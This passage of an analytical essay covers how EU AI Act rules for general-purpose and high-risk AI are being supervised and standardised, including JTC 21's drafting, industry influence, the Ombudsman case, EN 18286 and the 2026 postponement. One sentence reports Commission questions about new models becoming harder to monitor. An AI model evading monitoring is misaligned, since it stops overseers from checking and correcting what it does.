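Developers cannot obtain the stronger protection yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026, says that the Commission had not requested any standards for GPAI models. The procedure that leads to a presumption of conformity cannot begin without a request.

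### How much of product law is left

Kaminski and Selbst think the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) departs from the product safety framework behind the rest of the Act. The Commission drafted its proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT, and negotiators later added provisions that "mimicked some of the concepts" but relied on different institutions. GPAI models do not undergo conformity assessment, and the AI Office, rather than national market surveillance authorities, supervises their developers.

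The opposite reading, that the chapter keeps the logic of product law, has some merit. The Act still states broad duties and leaves the methods to a voluntary technical document, and a company may choose another method and defend it. Kaminski and Selbst themselves compare the documentation duties to those for high-risk systems. They find it odd that Article 40 presumes GPAI models to be "in conformity" when the Act never requires conformity of them. But the presumption in Articles 53 and 55 covers the developer's obligations under the chapter, so there is something to conform to.

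The two readings mostly concern different parts of the system. The GPAI chapter gets its technical detail in much the same way as product law does, and Pouget wrote most about this part. Kaminski and Selbst are right that the chapter departs greatly from product law on whether a product may go on sale. The company selling hiring software must at least assess it before sale, while a GPAI developer has no equivalent step. The chapter also does not require the model to be accurate.

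Much therefore depends on supervision after release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These evaluators could come to resemble notified bodies, except that they would have no power to refuse a certificate.

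The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler writes that the requests suggest the office expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the code or found another way to comply. The office has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report problems.

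In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter whose signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. According to Uuk, the groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

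## 2023 to 2026: who wrote the standards and what they delivered

In May 2023 the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request for high-risk systems, asking for standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, by April 2025. The two organisations had already set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but they missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission amended the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

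The first deadline was optimistic. Pouget and Zuhdi estimated that a standard usually takes about three years, but the Commission allowed 23 months. It also sent the request while the Act was still under negotiation. The final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so the experts had it for only the last nine months. The Commission had already listed a revision of the request in its 2024 standardisation programme, so it probably expected the first version to go out of date. The second deadline was almost certainly unrealistic, because it left two months for standards that the national bodies had not yet seen as complete drafts.

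### Why the work was slow

Part of the explanation is that the experts who write the standards are volunteers who fit the drafting around their ordinary jobs. They also work by consensus, which in standardisation means general agreement, with no sustained opposition from any important interest group on a substantial issue. A chair can't simply outvote a consumer group that objects to a clause on bias, or a large software company that objects to a testing requirement, so someone has to find wording that both will tolerate.

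There was also a dispute over whether to adopt existing international standards, which would have been the quickest course. Many of these treat risk as a threat to an organisation's objectives. For the company selling hiring software, that would mean lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, whereas the Act is concerned with the risk to the applicant. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wanted standards that deal with risks to individuals, apply to the AI system as a product, and are prescriptive enough for someone to check. This ruled out simply adopting the existing management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, so JTC 21 wrote its own standard on quality management.

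In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. They may now publish a draft without a separate formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. They also assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that the organisations made it clear that speed was a priority.

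Skipping the formal vote denies national bodies the chance to check what the working group did with their comments and to reject the text if they are dissatisfied. A country that has doubts about a draft must then either oppose it at the enquiry or trust the group to fix it. A small drafting group also makes it harder for organisations with few experts to follow the work.

### Industry's part in the drafting

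Volunteers need an employer who will pay for their time, and companies can afford this more easily than charities. In 2023 Pouget thought weak standards were most likely if the EU left the work entirely to bodies with large industry interests. Yet in 2024 he and Zuhdi urged CEN and CENELEC to draw on two groups made up largely of AI companies. One was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The other was the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development and whose members also include universities.

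These positions are consistent as long as the companies supply knowledge and somebody else decides how much risk is acceptable. Few people outside the leading developers have worked on the largest models and seen how their safeguards fail, so a standard written without those developers might well prescribe methods that do not work. Pouget and Zuhdi also wanted the Commission to set the thresholds for fundamental rights with civil society, which would have kept the most political choices away from industry.

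In practice the two roles are hard to separate. An expert who explains how to measure bias usually also proposes a metric, and the choice of metric can determine whether the hiring software passes. The 2024 advice is therefore consistent with the 2023 warning only if someone outside the industry has real power to reject the result.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. These figures are only indirect evidence of influence, because consultants have many kinds of clients and one would expect a committee on machine learning to include people who build it. The members also don't vote on the drafts. National committees do, but companies sit on those too, so their votes may not correct the imbalance.

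The standards bodies stress that many kinds of people take part. A JTC 21 presentation published by the Council of the EU lists researchers, consumers and NGOs among those who "collectively agree on the content of the standards", and mentions a special task group on inclusiveness. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports on the committee's work for outsiders in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. These examples answer the complaint that civil society was absent, but they don't show whether it was outnumbered, as critics also complained.

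### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint had to be about the Commission. The group argued that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

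Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She asked the Commission how it monitors the standards and asked to inspect its documents. The Commission replied by pointing to its earlier contacts with the group, which included written answers and a meeting in January 2025. It also said it was not responsible for how the standards are drafted, according to MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*.

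This describes the procedure correctly but understates the Commission's part. In 2023 Pouget expected outside consultants to check the standards. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission still examine how each standard corresponds to the law, but the Commission also reviews the drafts itself. According to the JTC 21 presentation, the Commission's AI Office "participates actively in the working groups" and continuously assesses whether the drafts meet the request. The experts therefore learn of its objections while they can still change the text. The drawback is that the office judges texts it has helped to shape.

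In April 2026 Anjinho asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally require more transparency from the standards organisations, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work. She closed the case on 25 November and announced the outcome two days later. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

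Anjinho cleared the Commission of failing in its own duties but made several suggestions for greater transparency, announced under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her decision does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21, because she had no power to investigate the committee itself.

Campaigners have had more success in getting access to finished standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. The European Commission (2024) later acknowledged that the Court had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. A rejected job applicant could therefore ask the Commission for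 a cited AI standard instead of buying it. But the judgment concerned finished standards, so it helps much less if someone wants to read a draft, or to know who proposed a clause, while there is still time to object.

### The first standard, EN 18286

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. JTC 21 completed the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), in October 2025. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That suggests the national bodies voted a second time on this standard despite the new shortcut. CEN and CENELEC published it in July, just over three years after the original request and close to Pouget and Zuhdi's estimate.

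The Commission then cited the standard by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, effective 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have written policies and procedures covering the product's whole life. A company selling hiring software, for example, must have procedures for designing and testing the software, managing data, keeping records, monitoring the product after sale and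 reporting serious incidents. It must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each.

An auditor can check all of this. The standard is a good example of the kind of process standard that Gornet and Maxwell preferred, and it shows that Pouget was too pessimistic in 2023 when he suggested that AI standards might be impossible. But Article 17 was probably the easiest part of the request, because manufacturers in other industries have run quality management systems for decades. The harder duties are in Articles 9 to 15, and EN 18286 leaves their technical content to other standards. The hiring company can now follow a standard when it organises its bias tests, but it still has no standard for deciding whether to compare the pass rates or the error rates of men and women.

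Even the legal effect of EN 18286, the first standard cited, is not entirely clear. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in Section 3, so on a strict reading the Act does not expressly grant the presumption for it. Lawmakers seem to have assumed otherwise, because a paragraph they added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in both sections. In any case, a regulator would find it awkward to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission has cited.

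Makers of face recognition systems would still need a notified body for now, because EN 18286 does not cover the requirements in Section 2 and so does not restore their right to assess their own systems.

### The remaining drafts

The other main standards are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, matters most for hiring software, and it leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Two more, prEN 18283 and prEN 18284, deal with bias and the quality of data sets. The first part of prEN 18229 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covers accuracy and robustness.

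The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, supports Article 15, which requires protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs to make a model err. Cybersecurity is a more established engineering discipline than fairness. The 2026 amendments also give some manufacturers another way to comply, which doesn't exist for risk management or bias. An AI system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too.

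The Commission cited EN 18286 four months after its approval vote closed. At that pace, it could cite a standard approved in July 2027 shortly before the rules for hiring software begin to apply in December. A company selling this software would then have a few weeks to adapt its product, so the standards need to be ready well before December to be of much use.

### Postponing the law

Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by then the Commission had not cited any standards. In 2025 it had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August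 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied.

One clear advantage of the fixed dates is that the rules will apply whether or not JTC 21 finishes the standards, unless lawmakers amend the rules again. If the start had depended on the standards, a slow committee could have kept postponing the law, and companies that disliked the law would have had a reason to delay the work.

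The main argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to spend money guessing what the law required. The regulation's preamble cites the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and warns of a significant increase in costs. The hiring company would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant, build its product to match, and perhaps rebuild it when a standard appeared a year later. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also examined the difficulties the standards pose for AI providers. Two of the three have ties to CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, so theirs is partly an industry view. The problem is still real, and it is worse for a start-up than for a company with a large legal department.

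But the delay deprives applicants of sixteen months of protection, and for some products the loss will last longer. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the hiring company releases a new version in November 2027, it could sell that version to private employers for years without meeting the Act's requirements on bias or risk management. Discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected woman would have to suspect discrimination and then prove it. The delay would have been easier to defend if lawmakers had also set a date by which older systems must comply.

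The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the theory of the New Legislative Framework, under which a product law should be workable even without harmonised standards. Lawmakers cited late standards as a reason to postpone the rules, in effect admitting that many companies could not readily apply the requirements without standards.

The Commission could also adopt common specifications, but it had adopted none by July 2026, when the amendment's preamble listed them as late. It had some reason to hold back. Under one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to a standard's technical complexity before it turns to common specifications. To write specifications on fundamental rights, it would also have had to choose the thresholds that the experts in JTC 21 had been reluctant to choose.

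The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for further standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. These are to build on the harmonised standards already cited under both laws, but EN 18286 is the only one cited under the AI Act so far.
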